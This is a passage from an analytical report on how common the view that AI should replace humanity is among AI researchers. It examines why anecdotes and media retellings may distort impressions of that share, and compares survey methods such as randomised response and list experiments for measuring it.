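Impressions can be far off even if everyone is honest, because some people voice their views more often than others. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 AI researchers, 3% are successionists, and a listener hears 60% of them say so. The other 97% disagree, but the listener hears only 10% of them say so. The listener hears 18 people in favour and 97 against, so successionists make up about 16% of the people heard, more than five times their true share.

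If *p* is the true share, *a* is the chance that a successionist speaks up and *b* is the chance that anyone else does, the share among the people heard is

$$\frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}$$

Only the ratio of *a* to *b* matters. In the example it is six. If it were three, the listener would estimate about 8.5%, and if it were one, the estimate would be right. If we knew the ratio, we could work backwards from an impression like Critch's to the true share, but we don't, and it probably varies a good deal between listeners.

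People who think AI should replace humanity may be overrepresented among those who speak up on the subject. *Modeling opinion misperception and the emergence of silence in online social system* describes a "false consensus" bias, which leads people to overestimate how many others share their opinion and can encourage them to express unpopular ones. A successionist who thinks that half of their colleagues privately agree has less reason to keep quiet.

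Opponents may also have a reason to say less. Jasmine Sun told 80,000 Hours that among start-ups and venture capitalists "doomer" has become an insult for people who want to slow AI down or regulate it. She also described "vice signaling", a fashion for sounding careless about the consequences of technology because it is edgy and cool. In those circles, worried people would tend to keep quiet, and some of the others would say shocking things for effect. Sun thinks the insult matters less at the AI laboratories, where many staff are "doomers" themselves. A start-up party and a laboratory canteen could therefore leave very different impressions, even if successionists were equally common at both.

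A witness's interests also affect the ratio. A colleague who told Critch that humanity should make way for AI might never have mentioned it to an expert on computer chips. And a witness who finds the idea alarming, as all four prominent witnesses do, is more likely to notice it in an ambiguous remark.

Journalists also look for people who hold the view. According to the extracts on Slashdot, David Price first came across such views when a retweet of one of Richard Sutton's posts appeared in his X feed, and he then wrote an essay about people who think that way. This is a reasonable way to find a story, but AI researchers who want humanity to survive are unlikely to get a similar essay, so coverage can make the view seem more common than it is.

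### What listeners remember

People often judge how frequent something is by how easily examples come to mind, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the availability heuristic. The remark that "the monkeys" might still be running the show is much easier to recall than forty conversations about the price of computing power. If the listener in the invented example were twice as likely to remember each successionist as each opponent, successionists would make up 27% of the people remembered, although they are only 3% of the group.

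A representative sample of 1,991 Americans made a similar mistake, systematically overestimating how often other people debate (Bailey, White and colleagues, 2024, *Americans misperceive the frequency and format of political debate*). The researchers suspected that social media and well-publicised rows between strangers distort people's impressions. Respondents reported that most of their own debates were with family members and good friends, and that they often felt positive afterwards. Behaviour is easier to observe than belief, so we might expect guesses about how many people hold a half-hidden opinion to be worse.

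Disapproval can add to the error, and most people who write about successionism consider it very undesirable. *Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity* (2023) cites research showing that people tend to treat a small sample as representative of a whole population, and that media messages shift such estimates more easily when the subject is undesirable.

#### Jim and the open spaces

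Hearing one person repeat an opinion can make it seem widespread. In *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity*, Weaver, Garcia and colleagues (2007) gave 177 students comments from an imaginary focus group of five New Jersey homeowners on whether the state should preserve open space. Some students read one comment in favour, some read three from three different people, and the rest read the same three but were told that one man had made them all. The students then estimated what percentage of New Jersey homeowners agreed.

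| What the students read | Average estimate of support |
|---|---|
| One comment from one person | 57% |
| Three comments from one person | 66% |
| Three comments from three people | 72% |

Jim repeating himself raised the estimate by 9 points, even though he was still only one supporter. Three separate supporters raised it by 15. The pattern was the same among the 137 students who correctly remembered how many people had made the comments, so mixing Jim up with other people does not explain it. Weaver and colleagues think a repeated opinion feels familiar, and that people take this familiarity as a sign that many others share the opinion.

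Across their experiments, they report that one person saying something three times had on average 90% of the influence of three people each saying it once. That figure seems to compare the final ratings, which were already fairly high after a single comment. If we compare how far the estimates moved instead, Jim had about 60% of the effect of three people, which is still a lot given that he added nothing after his first comment.

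In another experiment, participants estimated support for a more moderate stance within a political party. Repetition by one person raised the average estimate from 43% to 63% among participants with no prior knowledge of the members' opinions, but didn't raise it among those who had such knowledge. Most readers don't know what AI researchers think about being replaced, so repetition is more likely to mislead them.

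Even prior knowledge protected people only briefly. Princeton students knew that campus opinion was against setting up professional schools, such as a law school. When one student argued for such schools three times, readers who gave their estimates immediately were not misled, but those who first spent about five minutes on an unrelated science article were. Similarly, a newspaper reader could learn that successionists are few and, a month later, remember only having heard a lot about them.

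These experiments tested students with little at stake, and most concerned unfamiliar local questions, so we can't apply their percentages to AI. But Jalbert and Pillai (2024), in *An illusory consensus effect*, also found that repeating information raises people's estimates of how much of the public believes it.

### One believer and 59 witnesses

In the real world, the repetition often comes from several people who met the same believer. The invented party of 60 random AI researchers has about a 70% chance of including a successionist if 2% of the field are successionists, and a 99.8% chance if 10% are. A guest who reports having met one therefore tells us very little about which share is correct, because the meeting was likely either way.

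Suppose only one of the 60 guests at a party is a successionist, but everyone hears his view. The other 59 can then truthfully say they have met a researcher who wants AI to replace humanity. If five of them tell a journalist about him without naming him, the journalist will have five honest accounts of the same person, perhaps from people at five different companies.

Readers don't fully correct for this kind of duplication even when they can see it. UNSW's *How can we get better at telling misinformation from reliable expert consensus?* (2022) describes experiments in which people judged claims supported by several sources. Participants found independent sources more convincing than sources that all relied on the same evidence, as long as it was clear how the sources were related. But they still gave the dependent sources some extra weight because there were several of them. One of the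 researchers, Dr Connor Desai, suggests this is because repetition makes a claim feel familiar, or because people assume so many sources must have chosen the best evidence available.

The relationship between sources is seldom so clear with successionism. A reader would have to notice that one article quotes another, which quotes an interview with a man describing people at parties.

### What keeps the view out of sight

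Social desirability bias works in the opposite direction. A tactful successionist will test the mood before speaking, or say nothing. Sun thinks edgy jokes and memes are "a release valve" for things people feel they can't say. So a successionist may present a sincere view as a joke, and listeners may reasonably assume it is only a joke.

In the last invented example, 10% of 1,000 researchers are successionists, but only one in five of them will admit it. An observer who spoke to everybody would find 20 successionists and report 2%. The observer would also report 2% if 4% held the view and half of them admitted it, or if 20% held it and a tenth of them admitted it. Without knowing how many people conceal the view, the observer can only treat 2% as a minimum.

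Even the minimum is correct only if everyone who claims to be a successionist is one. If 1% of the other 900 researchers claim this to be provocative, the observer will count 29 successionists, nine of whom don't mean it.

Promises of anonymity make people franker but keep them out of the public record. Sun said she had met the two men she described under off-the-record terms or the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they heard at a meeting but not who said it. Nobody else can ask the men what they meant or check whether their work fits what they said. Someone who counts successionists by collecting names will miss both men, along with the laboratory researcher who told Samuel he was "okay" with humans not surviving.

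Employees of AI companies have another reason to be careful: a company that has told customers and governments that its products will benefit humanity is unlikely to welcome an engineer saying publicly that AI should replace humanity. People who state the view under their own names tend to have less to lose. Sutton is a professor who has won his field's highest award, and Daniel Faggella has made the subject his public cause.

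Named quotations tend to miss laboratory staff, while anecdotes from parties overrepresent the people who talk most. For staff at the leading companies, we can't assume that the anecdotes are more misleading than the quotations. The view could be rarer than partygoers think and still more common than the public record suggests.

### How the reports changed in the retelling

Price was careful about numbers in his Wall Street Journal essay. He described industry figures who were "untroubled" by the thought that AI might push humanity aside, and called their view "a niche position in the AI world" with some influential believers. Slashdot repeated both descriptions under a headline that included the words "Unconcerned If AI Defeats Humanity".

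Futurism's version was Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*. The headline presents people who were untroubled by a possibility as hoping for it, and doing so secretly, although Sutton and Faggella had both explained their views to a newspaper. The article also drops the word "niche" entirely.

Landymore's text is fairer than his headline. He writes that "some" of the people leading the industry are "pretty okay with" humanity being replaced, and notes that Sutton doesn't make the decisions at a big technology company. He also quotes Lanier's remark that the number of believers is small, but the remark appears about halfway down, and many people who saw the headline won't have read that far.

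Samuel's article and the descriptions of it differ on how common successionism is. Vox published the article on 28 May 2026 with a subtitle about creating a new humanism before the successionists "win", and Samuel wrote that theirs was not a fringe view. A summary on the news site Feedbagel nevertheless describes "a fringe but growing movement". Vox's own podcast, The Gray Area, interviewed Samuel in an episode called *The people who want AI to replace us*, and the episode description also calls successionism a growing movement. A regular listener would have heard about successionists from Lanier on the same podcast a year earlier, and might well think that they were turning up everywhere.

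*Could AI Succeed Humanity?*, a retelling on the Ukrainian news site 112.ua, omits a more important qualification, Samuel's remark that not everybody at the symposium called themselves a successionist. It says that attendees at Samuel's symposium argued that AI should succeed humanity even if that led to human extinction, although it also quotes Brad Carson, who had come to argue the opposite.

It also puts the symposium in September 2023, two years too early. Slashdot similarly misdates Larry Page's argument with Elon Musk to 2017, the year Tegmark published his account of it, instead of 2015. Such mistakes matter especially for counting, because a reader who sees both the right date and the wrong one may count a single event twice.

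Some retellings were accurate. Zershaaneh Qureshi asked Sun about people who would hand the future over to AI and said they were probably "a smaller subset", and Sun made a point of agreeing. They had room for that qualification because they were discussing the subject at length. Headlines have less room for it, at about a dozen words, and calling the view "niche" makes a story less interesting.

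#### The same host twice

Before the New York symposium, Faggella held one in San Francisco in June 2025, also called "Worthy Successor". According to the opening of WIRED's report, reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, it took place in a $30 million mansion on a cliff above the Golden Gate Bridge. Faggella told the reporter that the event was about a "posthuman transition" and not about AI that "eternally serves as a tool for humanity".

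Today's General Counsel's *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity's Future* (2025) summarised WIRED's report for company lawyers and put attendance at about 100. Torres cited the same event a month later, relying on Faggella's own description of a guest list that included researchers from "all the top Western labs". None of these accounts shows how many guests wanted humanity to be replaced.

Faggella appears in WIRED's report, Torres's article, Price's essay, Samuel's article and Kulveit's essay on how successionist ideas spread. Page appears in three of the five, and Sutton in at least two, so the later pieces add few new people.

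### "Wildly popular"

Torres makes the boldest claim about how common the view is, writing in the July 2025 article on "digital eugenics" that the wish to replace our species with autonomous AI has become "wildly popular within Silicon Valley over the past decade". The article offers five pieces of evidence: Lanier's remarks on The Gray Area, Faggella's San Francisco symposium, and quotations from Page, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Derek Shiller.

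Shiller argues that we should one day engineer our own extinction and use the Earth's resources for artificial creatures with better lives. He clearly endorses replacing humanity, but a philosopher's argument is not evidence of what people in Silicon Valley believe. Page's words come from Tegmark's account of one party.

A writer can quote a condition and still ignore it when classifying someone's view. Yudkowsky said he would sacrifice humanity if that were "the only way, and a reliable way" to create superintelligences that cared about each other and had fun. Torres quotes this condition but still includes him among people whose views "aim to supplant the human species". Yudkowsky has spent years trying to stop companies from building superintelligence. He accepts the sacrifice only in a hypothetical case, so he is at most a conditional successionist.

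Lanier's remarks are the only part of the evidence that bears on how many people hold the view. As the party example shows, someone with his social life would meet believers even if they were 2% of the field. Three months after Torres's article appeared, Lanier said the number of believers was small. Torres couldn't have known that in July, but it removes most of the support for "wildly popular", at least as a description of AI researchers.

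In the article, "wildly popular" refers specifically to people who want autonomous AI to replace us. Torres's wider category of pro-extinctionists is certainly larger, but the article gives no figure for either group.

### Four verdicts

| Who gave the verdict | Verdict | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|
| Price, as quoted by Slashdot | "A niche position in the AI world" | Lanier's impression, and conversations with believers |
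| Sun, on 80,000 Hours | "More niche" than hope or fatalism, and not a common belief in the laboratories | Off-the-record interviews with laboratory researchers, and two influential men |
| Samuel, in Vox | "Not a fringe view" | A symposium, a laboratory researcher, and links to investors and government |
| Torres | "Wildly popular within Silicon Valley" | Lanier's remarks, a symposium, and quotations from three people |

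Lanier is the source of both the first verdict and the last. In his essay, Price describes wondering how common the idea was among AI people and then going to see Lanier. So "niche" and "wildly popular" come largely from two conversations with Lanier, not from competing bodies of evidence. One of those conversations included a remark about numbers.

This also means that Price and Lanier shouldn't count as two independent judgments that the view is "niche". Sun's verdict is more independent, and it is the only one of the four based on a series of interviews with laboratory researchers. I would give it the most weight for that group, though she didn't ask them about succession either. Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* lists several ways people who build AI reassure themselves, such as thinking that the good guys should get there first, and calls successionism a "less common" one.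 He gives no count, but as an opponent of successionism he had no obvious reason to understate how common it is.

Samuel's verdict is hard to compare with the others because, as noted earlier, it seems to be about influence.

Such large disagreements occur even over things that should be easier to count. The work on social bots mentioned earlier lists estimates of the share of Twitter accounts that were fake or automated. Twitter reported 5% in its annual report, Musk claimed as much as 20%, and academic researchers estimated 9% to 15% in 2017. People disagreed about what a bot was, and some of those making the estimates had money at stake. But they could at least examine accounts, while Price, Sun, Samuel and Torres had to rely on what people chose to tell them, and none of the four gives a percentage.

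### What the sceptic still has to explain

The best reply to a sceptic who sees almost nothing here beyond Faggella, Sutton and repetition is that Critch, Lanier, Sun and Samuel all describe things people said to them directly. Retelling can multiply reports of a conversation, but the original conversation still has to take place. The man at Sun's workshop brought up monkeys without being asked about them. In 2014, long before the recent articles could have influenced him, Lanier was already describing people who welcomed a takeover by computers.

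These witnesses are not completely independent, since some of them may have met the same people, but they move in different circles.

If only one AI insider in 10,000 were a successionist, a field of 50,000 people would have five. Sutton, the researcher who sat beside Samuel and the two men Sun met could be four of them. That would leave only one person to account for everybody who spoke to Critch and everybody Lanier has met at dinner.

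A share that close to zero is believable only if several witnesses made things up or badly misunderstood what they heard. One in 1,000 is harder to rule out, because Critch's contacts may be very unusual. Above about 1%, the anecdotes barely help narrow down the share, because people who go to as many dinners as Lanier would have much the same stories whether the true share were 2% or 8%.

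## How could the share be measured?

A survey of ordinary size could estimate the share much better than anecdotes can, if it asked about replacement directly and the right people answered honestly. Suppose 3% of some group are successionists, and we want an estimate within one percentage point of the truth, with 95% confidence.

### Choosing whom to ask

The organisers should survey one group at a time, because each needs its own sampling frame. AI Impacts found contact details for about 20,000 conference authors through six publication venues, and anyone could repeat that.

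Laboratory staff are harder to reach because companies rarely publish staff directories, whereas universities often do. *Questionable Research Practices and Misconduct Among Norwegian Researchers* describes a survey emailed to 31,206 people on public staff lists, nearly the whole research community in Norway. *Researchers’ perceptions of research misbehaviours* is a better model for a laboratory, because institutions in Amsterdam shared the contact details of 7,548 researchers for the study under a formal data-sharing agreement. An AI company could make the same arrangement with an outside university.

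The Amsterdam team included only people who did research at least one day a week. A similar check would exclude a company's recruiters and salespeople from a count of its researchers.

The organisers should also record each person's job, seniority and country before sending invitations, so they can compare people who answered with those who didn't. *Prevalence of responsible research practices among academics in The Netherlands* describes a survey whose organisers couldn't do this because they had no reliable national figures for the people they wanted to study.

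Company leaders are too few to sample. If a list has 40 founders and chief executives, the organisers should ask all 40 and report a count, such as "2 of the 31 who answered".

### Wording the questions

Every respondent would read the same scenario: "Suppose that by 2100 no humans are alive, not even people who have merged with machines, and AI systems have taken their place." They would then answer yes, no or unsure to four statements, shown in random order.

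| Statement | Attitude |
|---|---|
| "This would be a good outcome, and people should help to bring it about." | Endorsement |
| "This would be acceptable if the AI systems met certain standards, but not otherwise." | Conditional acceptance |
| "I do not mind whether this happens or humans survive." | Indifference |
| "This would be a bad outcome, but I expect it to happen." | Resignation |

Anyone who says yes to any of the first three statements counts as a successionist, and anyone who says yes only to the last counts as resigned. The organisers should report contradictory answers, such as calling the outcome both good and bad, as unclear. They also need a category for people who fit none of the statements, such as someone who would welcome replacement but thinks nobody should speed it up.

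Respondents who choose conditional acceptance should state their standards, since these vary widely. Asking about a second scenario, in which humans live on under permanent AI rule, would identify people who accept a handover but not extinction.

AI Impacts tests its questions by asking people to take the survey while saying aloud what they think each question means. The same test would be valuable here because some people may take "acceptable" to mean "not worth fighting over".

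A loaded question could produce almost any answer. "Should humanity be open to passing the torch to wiser and kinder minds?" encourages people to say yes, because it assumes that the AI meets a high standard and leaves out that everyone would be dead. "Would you let machines wipe out everyone you love?" is loaded in the other direction, and even Sutton, who wants change to be voluntary, would presumably say no.

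The invented group of 1,000 researchers from the start of the report contained 10 endorsers, 20 conditional accepters and 20 people who didn't mind, so the four statements should identify 5% as successionists. All 50 might say yes to the question about the torch, along with the 40 who would accept a slow and voluntary replacement, the 60 who want to merge with machines, and perhaps 90 others who merely want AI to have more say in government. The share would then be 24%. If only three endorsers said yes to the hostile question, the share would be 0.3%, even though the people and their opinions were the same.

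### How many answers?

For a direct question put to a random sample, the number of answers needed is

$$n = \frac{z^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

where *p* is the true share, *m* is the margin of error and *z* is 1.96. With a share of 0.03 and a margin of 0.01, this comes to about 1,120. A small group needs fewer, because the sample covers more of it: in a company with 2,000 researchers, about 720 answers would do. To compare conference authors with laboratory staff at this precision, the organisers would need a full sample of each.

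### Protecting the people who answer

According to *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020), people distort their answers only when they have somebody in mind, think that person could find out or guess their answer, believe that person prefers a particular answer, and fear some bad consequence if they don't give it. An AI lab employee who thinks of their employer could easily meet all four conditions.

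The organisers can stop an employer from finding out how individual employees answered. A university should hold the answers, and the company should never see them. The system can record who has replied in order to send reminders and payments, but it should store that list separately from the answers. The organisers should also promise not to publish results for small teams.

Scientists sometimes admit to misconduct in surveys. Fanelli (2009), in *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?*, pooled seven surveys and found that about 2% admitted they had fabricated, falsified or modified data at least once. Accepting succession is only an opinion, so it should be easier to admit, but some people would probably still hide it. Survey researchers have developed indirect methods for such cases that conceal each person's answer even from the organisers.

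#### Randomised response

In a randomised-response survey, chance decides whether a person answers truthfully. Peeters, Lensvelt-Mulders and Lasthuizen (2019) propose a digital spinner for this in *A Note on a Simple and Practical Randomized Response Framework*. The spinner might have 24 segments: 18 blank, three marked "yes" and three marked "no". Respondents who land on a blank segment answer truthfully, and the others give the answer shown. Only the respondent knows where the spinner landed.

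A "yes" therefore reveals little about the person who gives it. If 3% of the group are successionists and everyone follows the instructions, someone who says yes has an 18% chance of being a successionist.

The organisers can still estimate the share, because they know how many forced answers to expect. If λ is the proportion of people who say yes, the estimate is

$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{\lambda - 1/8}{3/4}$$

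If the true share were 3%, 14.75% of respondents would answer yes. To estimate the share to within one percentage point, the organisers would need about 8,600 respondents. About 1,270 of them would answer yes, roughly 1,075 because of the spinner and fewer than 200 because they were successionists answering truthfully. Chance variation in the number of forced answers would make the number of truthful yes answers harder to estimate.

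*Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors* describes a Dutch survey in which 6,813 academics answered questions about misconduct using randomised response. The survey estimated that 4.3% had fabricated data, with a 95% interval of 2.9–5.7%. If a direct question had given the same result, the interval would have been about 3.8–4.8%.

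Some people also don't answer as the spinner directs. Peeters and colleagues note that innocent respondents may refuse to say yes for fear of looking guilty. If 20% of people said no wherever the spinner landed, and the true share was 3%, the estimate would be about minus 1%.

#### List experiments

A list experiment hides the sensitive statement among harmless ones. Half the respondents, chosen at random, might see four statements such as "I have lived in more than one country" and say how many, but not which, they agree with. The other half would see the same four plus "It would be acceptable for AI to replace humanity." If the first half average 2.00 and the second half 2.03, the estimated share who agree with the added statement is 3%.

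The other statements on the list, such as those about how many countries a respondent has lived in, make the counts vary far more than the sensitive statement can add to the average. If the counts have a standard deviation of 1 and the two halves of the sample are the same size, the organisers need about 154,000 people to estimate the share to within one percentage point. Counts in past list experiments have varied somewhat less, but with the average values that Blair and colleagues give, the organisers would still need about 120,000.

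| Method | Answers needed | Invitations at a 15% response rate |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 1,120 | 7,500 |
| Randomised response | 8,600 | 57,000 |
| List experiment | 154,000 | Over 1 million |

AI Impacts could find only about 20,000 authors to invite. Giving everyone two lists, with the sensitive statement in one of them, roughly halves the number of people needed, but that is still far too many. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) describes a double-list survey that couldn't establish whether the order of the lists mattered, because the 95% interval for that effect ran from about minus 4 to plus 17 percentage points.

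Small list experiments are nearly useless for measuring how common a rare view is. *Estimating the prevalence of researcher misconduct* describes a survey of 187 British academics, of whom about 100 completed the list questions. If the number of items they reported had a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error for the estimated share would be about 39 percentage points.

#### When the cure is worse

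People use indirect methods, such as list experiments, to stop respondents from hiding a view, but if few people hold the view, hiding it changes the estimate only slightly. If 3% of researchers are successionists and all of them deny it, a direct question underestimates the share by three percentage points. A list experiment with 2,778 respondents, as many as AI Impacts had in 2023, would have a margin of error of more than seven points. If 40% of people held a view and half of them denied it, a direct question would be off by 20 points, and the same experiment could be well worth running.

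With 2,778 respondents, randomised response would have a margin of error of about 1.8 percentage points. It would usually give a more accurate estimate than a direct question to which half the successionists lied, provided that they told the truth when the spinner required it.

That proviso is doubtful. Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, recruited 6,505 people online and gave them a chance to win $2 by cheating in one of two dice games. They then asked some participants directly whether they had cheated, and asked others by indirect methods. They could identify who had cheated in one game and work out how many had cheated in the other. Randomised response with forced answers did not reduce lying.

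They also tried the crosswise model, which pairs the sensitive question with a harmless one and asks only whether the two answers are the same. With this method, fewer cheats denied cheating, but more honest people were wrongly counted as cheats. No indirect method worked better than the direct question.

*Nothing but the truth?* suggests that some people don't understand the crosswise instructions and answer at random. On average, the estimate counts half of these people as successionists. If 5% of respondents answered at random, a true share of 3% would be estimated at just over 5%.

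### People who tick the wrong box

Careless answers affect direct questions too. Suppose that every successionist answers correctly but 2% of everybody else ticks the wrong box. The measured share is then

$$0.03 + 0.97 \times 0.02 = 0.0494$$

or 4.9% instead of 3%, and about four in ten of the apparent successionists are mistakes. If the true share were 0.5%, the survey would report 2.5%, and four in five would be mistakes. The same error rate would hardly matter for a view held by half the group, which would read as 51%. Rare views suffer because there are so many more non-holders to make mistakes.

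An error rate of 2% is realistic. *List Experiment Design, Non-Strategic Respondent Error, and Item Count Technique Estimators* (Ahlquist 2018) discusses a list experiment that included abduction by aliens. Of the people who saw that item, 36 (2.4%) claimed every experience on the list: being abducted, serving on a jury, having their taxes audited, having a flight cancelled and receiving telemarketing calls, all in the same year. In an earlier survey by the same team, about electoral fraud, most of those who claimed every item seemed to be rushing to finish.

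In a list experiment, someone who always claims to agree with every statement is indistinguishable from a successionist, because adding the statement about replacing humanity raises their count by exactly one. If 3% of respondents did this, the experiment would estimate a true share of 3% as 5.9%.

AI researchers may answer more carefully than members of an internet panel, or they may be more likely to answer as a joke. The organisers could check how many answers are unreliable by including a statement that is true of almost nobody, such as having published at a conference that doesn't exist. They could also ask each apparent successionist to confirm the answer. If the 2% are random mistakes, only about one person in 2,500 would make the same mistake twice. This second question would not screen out people who were joking, because they would confirm their answer.

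The measurement is delicate, though discarding careless participants would help. Höglinger and Jann included a question to identify untrustworthy participants, and about 3% failed it, which is as large as the share we are trying to measure.

### People who never answer

Suppose 15% of the people invited to a survey respond, and 3% of the respondents are successionists. From the survey alone, the true share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 0.45% (0.15 × 3%), if no nonrespondents are successionists, to 85.45% (0.45% + 85%), if all of them are.

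| Response rate | Lowest possible share | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.45% | 85% |
| 50% | 1.5% | 51.5% |
| 80% | 2.4% | 22.4% |
| 95% | 2.9% | 7.9% |

These limits don't account for chance, and they assume that everyone who answers does so correctly. Sending more invitations doesn't narrow them, because their width depends on the proportion of invited people who answer, not the number.

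It is not credible that 85% of AI researchers are successionists, but our reasons for rejecting that figure come from outside the survey. If we assume the view is between half and twice as common among non-respondents as among respondents, the true share is between about 1.7% and 5.6%. Someone who thinks successionists avoid surveys much more than this assumption allows can reasonably reject the range.

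AI Impacts announces its survey in advance, sends many reminders and pays respondents, but its response rate in 2023 was only 15%. It looked up details of many people who hadn't answered and found that women responded at about two-thirds of the overall rate. Giving women's answers more weight can correct for this, but only if the women who answered have much the same views as those who didn't.

It would be better to spend the money on telephoning 300 randomly chosen non-respondents and offering them a larger payment. If 80% of them answered and 3% of those were successionists, the possible range for the share would narrow from 0.45–85% to about 2.5–19.5%, ignoring sampling error. That is still wide, but the estimate would depend much less on assumptions about people who didn't answer.

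### Reporting the answers

The organisers should publish a separate figure for each attitude before adding any together. If 11 of 1,120 respondents endorsed replacement, the share would be 1%, with a 95% interval of about 0.5% to 1.8%. The headline "3% want AI to replace humanity" would be wrong if two-thirds of that 3% were indifferent or would accept it only under certain conditions. Resigned and unsure respondents should each have their own figure, outside the total. The organisers should also publish the exact wording of the scenario and statements beside the results.

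### Three practical options

The cheapest option is to add the four statements to AI Impacts' next survey. AI Impacts usually shows each question to 5% to 50% of respondents, so it could put the statements to 1,120 people by asking 40% of a sample as large as 2023's. If only 1,580 people responded, as in 2024, it would have to ask 71% of them. The survey invitation doesn't mention succession, so the subject wouldn't attract believers or put off opponents. If non-respondents were broadly similar to respondents, the result would show whether the share among conference authors is nearer 1% or 10%. It would provide little evidence about the share among laboratory staff.

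An anonymous poll inside the laboratories could test Kulveit's idea that people closer to dangerous work find successionism more attractive. It would need the same statements as the survey of conference authors, and preferably a much higher response rate. Companies have a reason to refuse, since a published figure such as "4% of our researchers would accept human extinction" would embarrass them. They might agree if several took part and the university published only the combined result. Employees could run a poll without permission, but passing a link between friends would reintroduce the selection effects that a sampling frame is meant to prevent.

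Structured interviews with randomly chosen researchers would be the best way to find out what people mean. Vael Gates's interviews show that AI researchers will talk at length about the risks of their field. A hundred interviews would give only a rough percentage, but an interviewer can ask whether a "yes" was a joke, which AI the person had in mind, and whether they would still say yes if it meant that people alive today would die.

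An interviewer's presence can also make people less honest. Höglinger and Jann cite a study in which university alumni were most likely to deny poor grades when a human interviewer asked the questions. Interviewees should therefore answer the four statements privately on a screen before the conversation. Comparing those answers with what they say in the conversation would show how often the tick-boxes misclassify people, such as someone who ticks "no" but then argues that AI should replace humanity.
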